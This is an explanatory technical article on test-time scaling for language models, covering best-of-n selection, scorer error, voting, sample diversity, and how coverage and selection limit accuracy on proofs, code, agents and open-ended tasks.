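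C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over the answers y that π* gives.

A large C means poor coverage, because π rarely generates the answers that π* produces. If π* is π restricted to its correct answers, and p is the probability that π answers correctly, each correct answer is 1/p times as likely under π* as under π, so C = 1/p.

Provably, no method of using the scores can guarantee a worst-case loss below ¼ε√C compared with π*. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts (C = 100) and the scorer's typical error ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.05.

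Best-of-n may not find a good answer with far fewer than C samples, but with too many it can return the answers on which the scorer is most wrong. Choosing among n samples can make any particular answer up to n times as likely as it was under π, so the mean squared error on the returned answer can be as high as nε². With ε = 0.02, the typical error could reach 0.2 with 100 samples and 1, the whole scale, with 2,500. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-n with an ideal n does as well as possible if π*(y)/π(y) is bounded for every answer, but not if only the ratio's average is bounded. In either case, best-of-n gets worse once n is too large.

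Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the choice can move away from the model's own distribution. It subtracts a penalty that grows as some answers become much more likely than they were under π. This penalty, the χ² divergence, is the same quantity as C − 1, computed for the new distribution instead of π*. Maximizing the average score minus β/2 times the penalty gives each answer the probability

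π(y) × max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's advantage then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and the highest score no longer wins every time. The software approximates this distribution by rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates at random with suitable probabilities.

In the example with the overrated answers, β = 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 0.65. The method would then return a correct answer 93% of the time and an overrated one 7% of the time, however many samples it could draw. With β below 0.002, it would always return an overrated answer. A developer therefore still has to tune β, as with n in best-of-n, but a β that works well continues to do so as the number of samples grows. On GSM8K with OASST as the scorer, Huang, Block and colleagues found that best-of-n improved and then declined,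 while their method did not decline.

Block later co-wrote a paper that is more favorable to best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block note that under the earlier theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, because π*(y)/π(y) is then 1/p for every correct answer. They add that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

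For answers whose quality varies by degree, such as essays, they replace both earlier measures. They judge a method by its win rate, the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh one from the original model. They judge a scorer by how often it ranks two of the model's answers in the wrong order. Doubling every score increases ε but doesn't change the ranking or which answer is returned. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse.

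Win rate seems the more natural measure for essays and conversation, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but nobody has a true numerical score. But it ignores how much better one answer is than the other, so it would be a poor choice where a few very bad answers cause most of the harm.

According to both papers, too many samples can make the returned answer worse. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant whose performance doesn't decline as samples are added. It penalizes an answer only when that answer becomes more than M times as likely as before. With M = 10, one simple way to stay within this limit is to return a random candidate from the top-scoring tenth. In the example, about 90% of the answers returned this way would be correct, even with thousands of samples.

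### Choosing the number of samples from data

These best-of-n results all depend on choosing n well. A developer with an answer key can draw a large pool of answers for some test problems and measure accuracy at each n. This is harder when the only data are past answers with one rating each, such as user feedback. Schweisthal and colleagues' method is designed for this situation, and it also works with models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

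The method reweights the past answers to estimate what best-of-n would have achieved. If a share u of the model's answers to the same question score lower than the recorded one, best-of-n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely, ignoring ties. This is the density from Gui and colleagues' formula. The developer estimates u by drawing extra answers, which don't need ratings. A second model predicts the ratings to reduce noise, and the reweighted real ratings correct its errors.

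The estimates become unreliable at large n because only answers near the top of the ranking get any weight. In the GSM8K experiment, 3,973 rated answers had an effective sample size of only about 25 at n = 256. The n with the highest estimate may therefore owe its position to chance. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a safer rule, which calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement at each n and chooses the n with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, the rule keeps a single sample.

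On Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where one sample was the best choice, picking the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of the trials, by an average of 0.82 points over all trials. The safer rule lowered it in 14% of the trials, by an average of 0.19 points. The theoretical guarantee of harm in at most about 5% of cases holds only with enough data, and here the confidence intervals at large n were too narrow.

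With a good scorer, caution reduces the gain in accuracy. For Gemma-2-2B with Skywork, the safer rule gained 20.6 points, compared with 22.9 for the highest estimate and 23.7 for always using 256 samples.

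## Does greater diversity make selection harder?

Greater diversity often makes selection harder, but accuracy can still rise. Accuracy is coverage times selection rate, so it rises whenever coverage grows by a larger factor than the selection rate shrinks. If coverage goes from 60% to 75%, a factor of 1.25, accuracy improves as long as the selection rate stays above 80% of its old value.

Expert-Sample, which chooses some of a model's experts at random, met this condition on GPQA-Diamond. In Chen and colleagues' results, coverage rose by 6.5 points while the selection rate fell only from about 69% to 68%. If we split the 3.5-point gain in best-of-n accuracy as before, the extra coverage contributed about +4.5 points and the poorer selection about −1.0. These figures are approximate, because the coverage and accuracy results may come from separate sets of samples.

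A weighted vote gained less from the same change. It averages the reward model's scores for samples with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest average. Its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.1%, while its selection rate fell from 72% to 69%. With about 13 newly covered questions, best-of-n gained a net seven correct answers and the weighted vote gained three. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, best-of-n gained an average of 4.3 points and the weighted vote 3.2.

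A high selection rate does little good if the pool is narrow. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) compares two ways of duplicating and discarding candidates during generation. With the one designed to preserve diversity, Qwen2.5-7B covered only 13.7% of its AIME problems, and a majority vote was right on about 12.2%. The selection rate was therefore 89%, but a perfect verifier could have added only 1.5 points.

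### How verifiers, votes and scorers respond to diversity

With a perfect verifier, accuracy equals coverage, so any change that raises coverage helps. The same change can make voting less accurate. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and a model draws 11 samples for each. With the usual prompt, a sample is correct 60% of the time on an easy problem and never on a hard one. With a set of varied prompts, the rates are 45% on easy problems and 10% on hard ones.

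| 11 samples per problem | Usual prompt | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 84% |
| Vote, if all wrong answers to a problem are the same | 38% | 18% |
| Vote, if all wrong answers are different | 50% | 66% |

The result of a large vote depends on the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer. On the easy problems, the varied prompts lower the correct answer's share by 15 percentage points. If those points all go to one wrong answer, that answer overtakes the correct one. If they are spread across many wrong answers, the correct answer stays ahead, and it also wins on some of the hard problems with only two or three votes. A change that lowers the success rate can therefore still help a vote if it lowers the leading wrong answer's share by more.

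Best-of-n accuracy depends on how the scorer rates the new correct candidates. In the example, accuracy is 84% if the scorer ranks them above the wrong ones. It stays at about 50% if the scorer gives correct solutions to hard problems lower scores than wrong ones, perhaps because the correct solutions use an unusual method.

On a problem that the model could not solve before, the new correct candidates will usually be a minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a trained scorer on problems with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples. When most of the samples were correct, voting was almost perfect and the scorer added nothing. When correct samples were a minority, the scorer picked one 93% of the time on Countdown puzzles but only 38% of the time on GSM8K. One likely reason is that a Countdown solution can be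 checked with simple arithmetic, while a wrong solution to a GSM8K word problem may contain no arithmetic error. How much a scorer gains from diversity can therefore vary greatly between tasks.

A few mistakes by a verifier can also cancel much of the benefit of extra coverage. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses one fixed pool of 32 samples for each of 512 GSM8K questions. A perfect verifier reached 77.2% accuracy, the same as coverage, and majority voting reached 45.5%. With a random 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier's accuracy fell to 53.1%, and with 30% reversed it fell to 28.7%, well below majority voting.

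By the formula for imperfect checks, selection is least reliable when correct candidates are rare. If a verifier misjudges 10% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones, the answer it returns is correct 90% of the time when half the samples are correct, but only 32% of the time when 5% are. With such a verifier, diversity that adds a few correct samples on hard problems therefore improves the returned answers much less than the rise in coverage suggests.

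### Varying the number of approaches with quality held fixed

Most methods that increase diversity also change how often a single sample is correct, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in accuracy. To avoid this problem, Lee and colleagues used 469 MATH problems that a small model could solve in at least three distinct ways. GPT-5.2 described the approaches, and a model then wrote several solutions following each one. From these solutions, they formed sets of equal size that used one, two or four randomly chosen approaches. The average quality of a single solution was therefore the same in every kind of set.

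The table shows the results for sets of 16 solutions, with selection rates in brackets. A process reward model chose the best-of-n answers.

| Model | Approaches | Coverage | Majority vote | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 81.7% | 58.1% (71%) | 67.0% (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 86.2% | 64.9% (75%) | 72.7% (84%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 69.3% | 45.0% (65%) | 46.5% (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 77.0% | 57.4% (75%) | 54.9% (71%) |
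| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 83.9% | 65.2% (78%) | 72.6% (87%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 89.2% | 71.6% (80%) | 78.8% (88%) |

Sets with two approaches scored in between. Greater diversity made selection easier here, since the selection rate rose in all six comparisons. For Llama's majority vote, better selection contributed about 7 of the 12.4 points gained, more than the extra coverage did.

Greater diversity can make selection by voting easier when different approaches lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of four approaches gives the correct answer 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, which is different for each approach. If many solutions from one approach are put to a vote, its wrong answer wins with 60% of the votes. If the solutions come equally from all four approaches, the correct answer wins with 40%, because each wrong answer gets only 15%.

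The comparison favors diversity because its baseline uses one approach picked at random, while an ordinary sample uses the approach the model tends to use, which may work better. The problems were also selected for having several workable approaches, and a stronger model wrote their descriptions. When GPT-4o-mini named the approaches itself, going from one to four raised voting accuracy from 67.4% to 69.8%, best-of-n accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%, and coverage from 84.6% to 86.7%. These gains were less than half as large as those with the stronger model's descriptions, and the best-of-n gain was not statistically significant.

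The model also has to be able to carry out an approach. Lee and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions using different approaches, and another to write one approach in three formats. On problems whose alternative approaches Qwen3-4B could follow successfully, the first version was 11.7 points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could follow them successfully, the first version's lead was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

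### More disagreement does not mean a better vote

Disagreement among samples is easy to measure without an answer key, but it doesn't show whether the new answers are right. Kozodoi and colleagues found that five answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 were not unanimous on 22.8% of questions when the same wording was repeated, 27.4% with paraphrases and 37.8% with misspellings. Voting helped most with paraphrases, which produced the middle level of disagreement.

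Their explanation is that a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so each new answer is at least plausible, while a misspelling can corrupt the question. The MATH500 figures fit this explanation well, since changing one character in a formula can turn it into a different problem. Paraphrases caused disagreement on 8.3% of those problems, hardly more than the 7.4% from repetition, but misspellings caused it on 38.0%.

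The ranking of the gains is less certain than the ranking of the disagreement rates. The gains from paraphrases and misspellings differ by only 0.6 points, and their confidence intervals overlap. The disagreement rates come from five benchmarks with a fixed number of answers, while the gains come from six benchmarks with the number of answers tuned for each method.

Temperature offers a clearer test because it can raise disagreement much further. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* measures its effect in a model that starts with only blanks and fills them in over many steps. The paper compares higher temperatures with a penalty applied while ten answers are generated together. The penalty makes a token less likely in one answer if other answers already have it in the same position. The table shows results on GSM8K, with disagreement measured as the share of sample pairs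 whose final answers differ.

| Setting | Disagreement | One sample | Coverage | Vote | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 | 15% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 54.5% | 86% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 51% | 47.8% | 79.9% | 60.7% | 76% |
| Temperature 2.5 | 64% | 41.3% | 81.3% | 62.0% | 76% |
| Temperature 3.0 | 89% | 16.7% | 62.8% | 35.6% | 57% |
| Temperature 0.6 with penalty | 47% | 56.2% | 86.8% | 73.1% | 84% |

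Up to a temperature of 2.5, the vote improved because coverage grew faster than the selection rate fell. At 3.0, single samples were so poor that everything got worse. The penalty produced about as much disagreement as a temperature of 2.0 without lowering the accuracy of single samples, and its vote was 12 points better than the vote at that temperature.

Part of this large gain comes from a weak baseline. The model did much better when it generated the answer in blocks of 32 tokens, and the penalty then raised voting accuracy on GSM8K only from 77.1% to 79.1%. On MATH, the penalty raised coverage from 56.8% to 59.9% but left voting accuracy at 40%, so the selection rate fell from 71% to 67%. Single-sample accuracy also fell, from 30.0% to 27.7%.

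Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, found a similar conflict in this kind of model. These models usually fill in the positions they are most confident about first, which can rule out alternative methods early. Making the order partly random raised coverage, but the added variety could make majority voting unreliable. Selecting answers with reward models largely offset this problem.

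Models that write from left to right also benefit from moderate temperatures. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025), raising the temperature, often up to about 1, made single samples less accurate but made the vote more accurate once there were enough samples. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) reports a turning point at about the same temperature for several selection methods with Llama 3 8B. At lower temperatures, the candidates were too similar for the choice of method to matter much.

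### When diversity raises coverage but not accuracy

Combining models almost always increases coverage, but a majority vote seldom beats the best single model. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested many combinations of models on two benchmarks, and every combination covered more questions than its best member answered correctly. With three models, a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of combinations. This rose to 19% when the best member was chosen on separate questions, which removes the advantage of picking it after seeing the results. The extra correct answers often lose the vote because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

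Too little diversity can also keep voting from helping. *Diversity Matters* (2026) finds that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gained less from voting when their answers depended more on one another. The large models in the study gave nearly the same answer every time and gained almost nothing. They may also have had fewer mistakes to correct, so the comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

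Predicting a Hacker News user's position shows the opposite problem. Zhao and colleagues tested three models, comparing a single answer to verbalized sampling with four candidates per list. The table's coverage figures for Gemini Pro and Qwen are accuracy divided by the reported selection rate.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Coverage, list | Selection rate, list | Accuracy, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
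| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 27.5% | 73% | 35% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 61% | 36% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 71% | 29% | 20.6% |

All three models more than doubled their coverage but became less accurate. The discussions had about six possible positions on average, so four different positions picked at random would cover roughly two-thirds of the tasks. Most of the extra coverage therefore required no knowledge of the user.

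## Which factor limits results on which tasks, and where should the budget go?

Software cannot check a guess about what a Hacker News user thinks, so the extra coverage on that task was of little use. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. Most tasks fall in between, and whether coverage or selection limits the results depends largely on how well software can check a candidate.

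### Formal proofs

With a proof checker, choosing a candidate takes almost no compute and accuracy equals coverage. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an open 32-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems written in Lean. Every attempt started from scratch and counted only if Lean accepted the proof without gaps and the text contained the original statement word for word. The second condition stops the model from proving an easier theorem instead.

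| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48 | 7.1% |
| 64 | 59 | 8.8% |
| 1,024 | 88 | 13.1% |
| 2,048 | 93 | 13.8% |

The last doubling used as much compute as all the earlier attempts together and solved five more problems. A better generator can solve far more than that. Leang and colleagues note that ByteDance's Seed-Prover, whose computing budget is unknown, had solved 331 of these problems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a system that proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition by running Claude Opus 4.7 in a loop with Lean.

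*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and formally checked every solution. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and about 3% succeeded, so a solution cost about $10,000 on average. Further attempts solved more problems, and two conjectures were solved in only one of three attempts. The average doesn't predict the cost of solving a particular conjecture, because a model may have no realistic chance of solving some of them.

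Cost estimates also need to include failed attempts. *h1* (2026), which compares two provers on Erdős problems, adds up the cost of all parallel attempts until one succeeds. If no attempt in a group succeeds, the group counts towards the failure rate but is left out of the average cost. If every group costs $100 and a quarter of them succeed, the average cost of a success is $100 by this measure, but the total spending per proof is $400.

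### Code

Unit tests are a weaker check than Lean, but they are often enough. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had models write 50 programs per task and returned one that passed the visible tests, breaking ties by highest average token log-probability. They counted it as correct if it passed separate hidden tests. The table shows results for a version of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to about one bit per weight.

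| Benchmark | One sample | Returned from 50 | Coverage of 50 | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.5% | 93.9% | 98.2% | 96% |
| MBPP+ | 68.9% | 82.5% | 87.3% | 95% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.6% | 34.9% | 35.4% | 99% |
| BigCodeBench | 19.2% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 88% |

On LiveCodeBench, selection is almost perfect, and nearly all failures occur on problems where no candidate is correct. On BigCodeBench, better selection could still add nine points.

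Selection becomes much harder when the model has to write its own tests. With 50 programs from a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests and 53.5% with the model's own. Galanti and colleagues traced such losses to three causes, using 500 programs per task:

1. No candidate is correct. This was the case for 57% of the LiveCodeBench problems.
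2. A correct candidate and a wrong one pass and fail exactly the same tests, so no rule based on those results can separate them. This cost between 5.4 and 18.6 points, depending on the benchmark, and BigCodeBench was the clearest example.
3. The tests do separate them, but the selection rule picks the wrong one. This cost 4.3 to 7.7 points.

Better tests would therefore help most on BigCodeBench, while LiveCodeBench mainly needs a better generator.

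### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so each candidate is a complete run. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on 496 tasks, giving them the tools for every kind of task at once. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.2 with four runs per task. The last column shows the results when the model compared its own runs in pairs and carried the winner forward.

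| Type of task | One run | Coverage of four | Chosen in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 26.6% | 38.2% | 32.7% |
| Coding | 23.8% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Reasoning over long documents | 33.3% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Tool use | 60.1% | 80.9% | 56.0% |

Pairwise choice recovered about 72% of the possible gain on coding but only 19% on long documents, and on tool use it did worse than a single run. Results also varied by model. With Qwen3-235B, pairwise choice recovered only 41% on coding.

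The reported figures for majority voting are higher but hard to interpret. With two runs and ties broken at random, voting is no better than a single run. Yet the reported result for voting with two runs on coding was 31.5%, almost exactly equal to the coverage, so the rule must have used other information to break ties.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 as an outside judge, and its figures were mostly lower still. These figures don't measure the accuracy of a returned answer either. With only one run to choose from, any method that must return an answer scores the same as that run, which was 26.6% on web search, but GPT-5's figure was 8.5%. That figure seems to show how often GPT-5 approved a correct run, and GPT-5 rejected many of them.

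An extended test on coding and tool use used 16 runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coverage kept rising, but neither the models' own selections nor GPT-5's closed the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer. Voting began to level off, while pairwise comparison started lower but improved faster. These are 2025 models, and newer judges may do better.

### Open-ended answers and designs

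Advice and explanations have no final answer that software can count or test. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* tested voting by meaning on three models of two to three billion parameters. The method grouped up to 64 answers by their embeddings and returned the most central answer of the largest group. On mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points. On open-ended prompts, where GPT-4o-mini rated the answers nearly 8 out of 10, it added at most 0.3 points.

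The samples were too similar for a vote to matter. For a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell into one group. When the prompt was "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers began the same way and differed only in the considerations they listed. Before instruction training, the same model's answers were much more varied, with 38% in the largest group, but they were worse. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the rating of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 points.

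This suggests that the candidates are the main limit, but the evidence is incomplete. The study rated only the answers its methods selected, so nobody knows how good the best of the 64 was. Embeddings can also group answers that share a layout but differ in content.

Computer-aided design is a clear case of good candidates going unused. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, had a model reconstruct 3D shapes from images and measured the overlap with the true shape, from 0 to 1. On shapes from a dataset the model hadn't trained on, one sample scored 0.41 on average and the best of 128 scored 0.83. Their selection rule, which returns the answer with the lowest median entropy over the tokens near its end, raised the score to 0.45, about a tenth of the possible gain.

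The same rule averaged 44.1% on seven mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, compared with 38.8% for one sample, 46.0% for majority voting and 66.8% for coverage with 32 samples. On difficult medical questions from HealthBench, which graders score against lists of criteria, it did 1.5% worse than a single sample. Giannone and colleagues explain that a confident answer doesn't necessarily meet all the criteria.

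### Commercial systems that run parallel attempts

Some companies sell more expensive versions of their reasoning models that use parallel computation. *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, a chapter of an online book, lists OpenAI's o1 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy as examples.

A customer who receives one answer can't tell from it whether the system took a vote, ranked the candidates or wrote a new answer after reading them all. But a customer who has some problems with known answers can compare the expensive version with a simple vote over several samples from the ordinary model that cost the same in total. If the expensive version does no better, there is little reason to pay for it.

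### A small model many times or a large one once?

In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared prices on the 300 software bugs of SWE-bench Lite, using the same tools with each model.

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These models and prices are long out of date, but the comparison shows how to do the calculation. The DeepSeek figure is coverage, so a user also needs a way to pick the working repair. If the selection rate were below 90%, the five attempts would have solved fewer bugs than Claude did with one. Below 81%, they would also have solved fewer than GPT-4o.

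"Large Language Monkeys" compares Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal computation, which allows roughly nine samples from the smaller model for each sample from the larger one. The smaller model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

Galanti and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder models on an Nvidia B200 processor. The smaller model needed about a quarter of the memory.

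| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed of 7B relative to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× |

The smaller model matched the larger one on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and beat it on the other two benchmarks. Only the smaller model benefited from the visible tests, because the larger one made a single attempt and had no candidates to choose between. The larger model would also improve with several attempts, so the result matters most to people whose computers don't have enough memory for the larger model.

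Eight samples from the 7B model take nearly twice as much arithmetic as one from the 32B model, so the speed needs explaining. To write each token, the hardware has to read all the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for several answers at once. If a model has P weights of b bytes each, and the hardware reads β bytes and performs F operations per second, one step for B answers takes about

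max(bP/β, 2BP/F) seconds.

The first term doesn't depend on B, so extra answers add almost no time until the two terms are equal, at B = bF/(2β). With 16-bit weights, this is about 295 answers on Nvidia's H100. Real systems slow down sooner. On MBPP+, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one.

This advantage applies to a computer with a single user, because in a busy data center other people's requests already fill the spare capacity. It also depends on how many attempts the small model needs. On two Apple laptop chips, every model that matched a single attempt by the 14B model in four attempts or fewer also finished sooner. The 3B model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench and was slower.

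Extra attempts help a small model most when it can solve the same problems as a large one, but less often. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model was 8.7 points behind the 32B model with one sample and 1.4 points behind in coverage with 50 samples. On LiveCodeBench, it was still 5.7 points behind with 50 samples.

### More samples or better selection?

A developer can find out which factor limits a task with a small experiment:

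1. Collect problems with known answers that resemble the real ones, and draw a large pool of samples for each, such as 64.
2. Calculate coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Random subsets of the pool give the results for smaller n without new samples.
3. See how much each figure gained from the last increase in n, and what that increase cost.

| Coverage | Accuracy of returned answers | Where to spend |
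|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Rising with it | More samples |
| Still rising | Flat or falling | Better selection |
| Flat | Well below coverage | Better selection |
| Flat | Close to coverage | A better model, or more varied samples |

DeepSeek-V3.2's tool-use results fit the second row. When the number of runs increased from two to four, coverage rose from 68.1% to 80.9%, but accuracy with pairwise choice fell from 58.0% to 56.0%. The one-bit model on LiveCodeBench belongs in the last row if its coverage has flattened by 50 samples. With short or multiple-choice answers, coverage may rise only because of lucky guesses, so the developer should first calculate the coverage that random guessing would give.

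Each candidate has to be generated and checked, so n candidates cost n(g + v), where g is the cost of generating one and v is the cost of checking it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the written checks cost about 80 times as much as the solutions, so nearly all the money for extra solutions would have gone to checking them. With a proof checker, v is close to zero, so nearly all the money can go to generation.

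Suppose coverage is 80% and the selection rate is 60%, so accuracy is 48%. Spending extra money on more samples would raise coverage to 84% but lower the selection rate to 58%, for an accuracy of 48.7%. Spending the same amount on better checks would raise the selection rate to 66%, for an accuracy of 52.8%.

### Should hard problems get more attempts?

With a reliable check, the software can stop as soon as a candidate passes, which leaves more samples for hard problems. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems with a per-sample success rate of 0.5 and 50 with a rate of 0.02. Giving every problem 20 samples takes 2,000 samples and covers 67% of the problems. Stopping at the first success, with a limit of 70 samples per problem, takes about the same total and covers 88%.

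Problems that the model cannot solve, however, would use up their full allowance. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) presents an agent that estimates its chance of success and stops early on proofs it is unlikely to find.

A simple version of such a rule follows from the beta distribution. If success rates across problems follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then after k failures the next attempt succeeds with probability

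α / (α + β + k).

An attempt is worth making as long as its probability of success times the value of a solution exceeds its cost. This probability falls with each failure, so there is no reason to resume after stopping. If a solution is worth $50 and an attempt costs $1, sampling stops after 48 failures when success rates are spread evenly (α = β = 1). With α = 0.3 and β = 1, where many more problems are nearly impossible, it stops after 14.

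Without a reliable check, extra attempts on the hardest problems often produce a rare correct answer that the selector fails to pick. It may then be better to spend the budget on problems of medium difficulty, or to change how the model generates answers. Giannone and colleagues estimate difficulty from the average entropy near the end of a first set of samples. On two 2026 mathematics contests, more than 90% of the problems they flagged as hard were hard for the model.

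One method for such problems pauses 16 partial solutions every 128 tokens, copies those with higher confidence and drops some of the others. On the hardest quarter of three years of AIME problems, this raised the average success rate of a single sample by 6.1 points. Each year's quarter contains only seven or eight problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Several attempts or one longer run?

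The money for ten attempts could instead pay for one much longer run. Li and colleagues tested longer runs by telling agents to continue whenever they tried to stop. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on coding rose from 13.9% with 64,000 tokens to 27.7% with 96,000, then fell to 18.4% with 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on tool use fell from 48.9% to 30.3% over the same range. Having the agent summarize its progress, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, often raised the scores but didn't prevent the eventual decline.

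Newer models may be better at using long runs. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, distinguishes models that stop improving at the amount of computation they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving "compute extrapolation". The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, where N is the amount of computation per task such that 99% of the training computation went to tasks using N or less.

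The "slope" compares performance beyond N with the trend below it. If f(C) is the trend's prediction for an amount of computation C, the slope is the number p for which the measured performance equals

f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)).

If a model scores 60% at N, the trend predicts 70% at 10N, and the model actually scores 65%, the slope is 0.5.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders usually can't measure it because they don't know N. If Tillman is right, the declines that Li and colleagues found with 2025 models are weak evidence about the newest ones. Developers can also train a model to coordinate many agents working in parallel. Voting needs no such training, but it stops improving once the most common answer stops changing.

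Theorem proving allows a closer comparison, because Lean's error messages tell the model what to fix. With 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 PutnamBench problems without corrections and 57 with them. The corrected attempts also used more text. Leang and colleagues therefore compared 184 of its corrected attempts, which solved 86 problems, with 1,024 fresh attempts by their own model, which solved 88. They judged the two equally costly by estimating the work of attention, the part of the network that looks back at earlier text. For a model that reads m tokens and writes a more, the estimate is

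ma + a(a + 1)/2.

By this measure, if the prompt is short, one long run takes about 16 times as much attention computation as 16 separate runs that are each a sixteenth as long. But attention is only part of the total computation, and vendors usually charge per token. The corrected attempts used about 39% fewer tokens than the fresh ones, so they would have been cheaper at a fixed price per token. The two models also differ, so the result doesn't show that fresh attempts are better in general.

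A system can also combine the two approaches. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a general model and a specialist prover, and refines their proofs up to a set limit. With at most 32 model calls per theorem, its success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the two models' average with 32 separate attempts, and it used 21.9% fewer calls. Its lead over the better model would be smaller than 12.8 points unless the two models were equally good.
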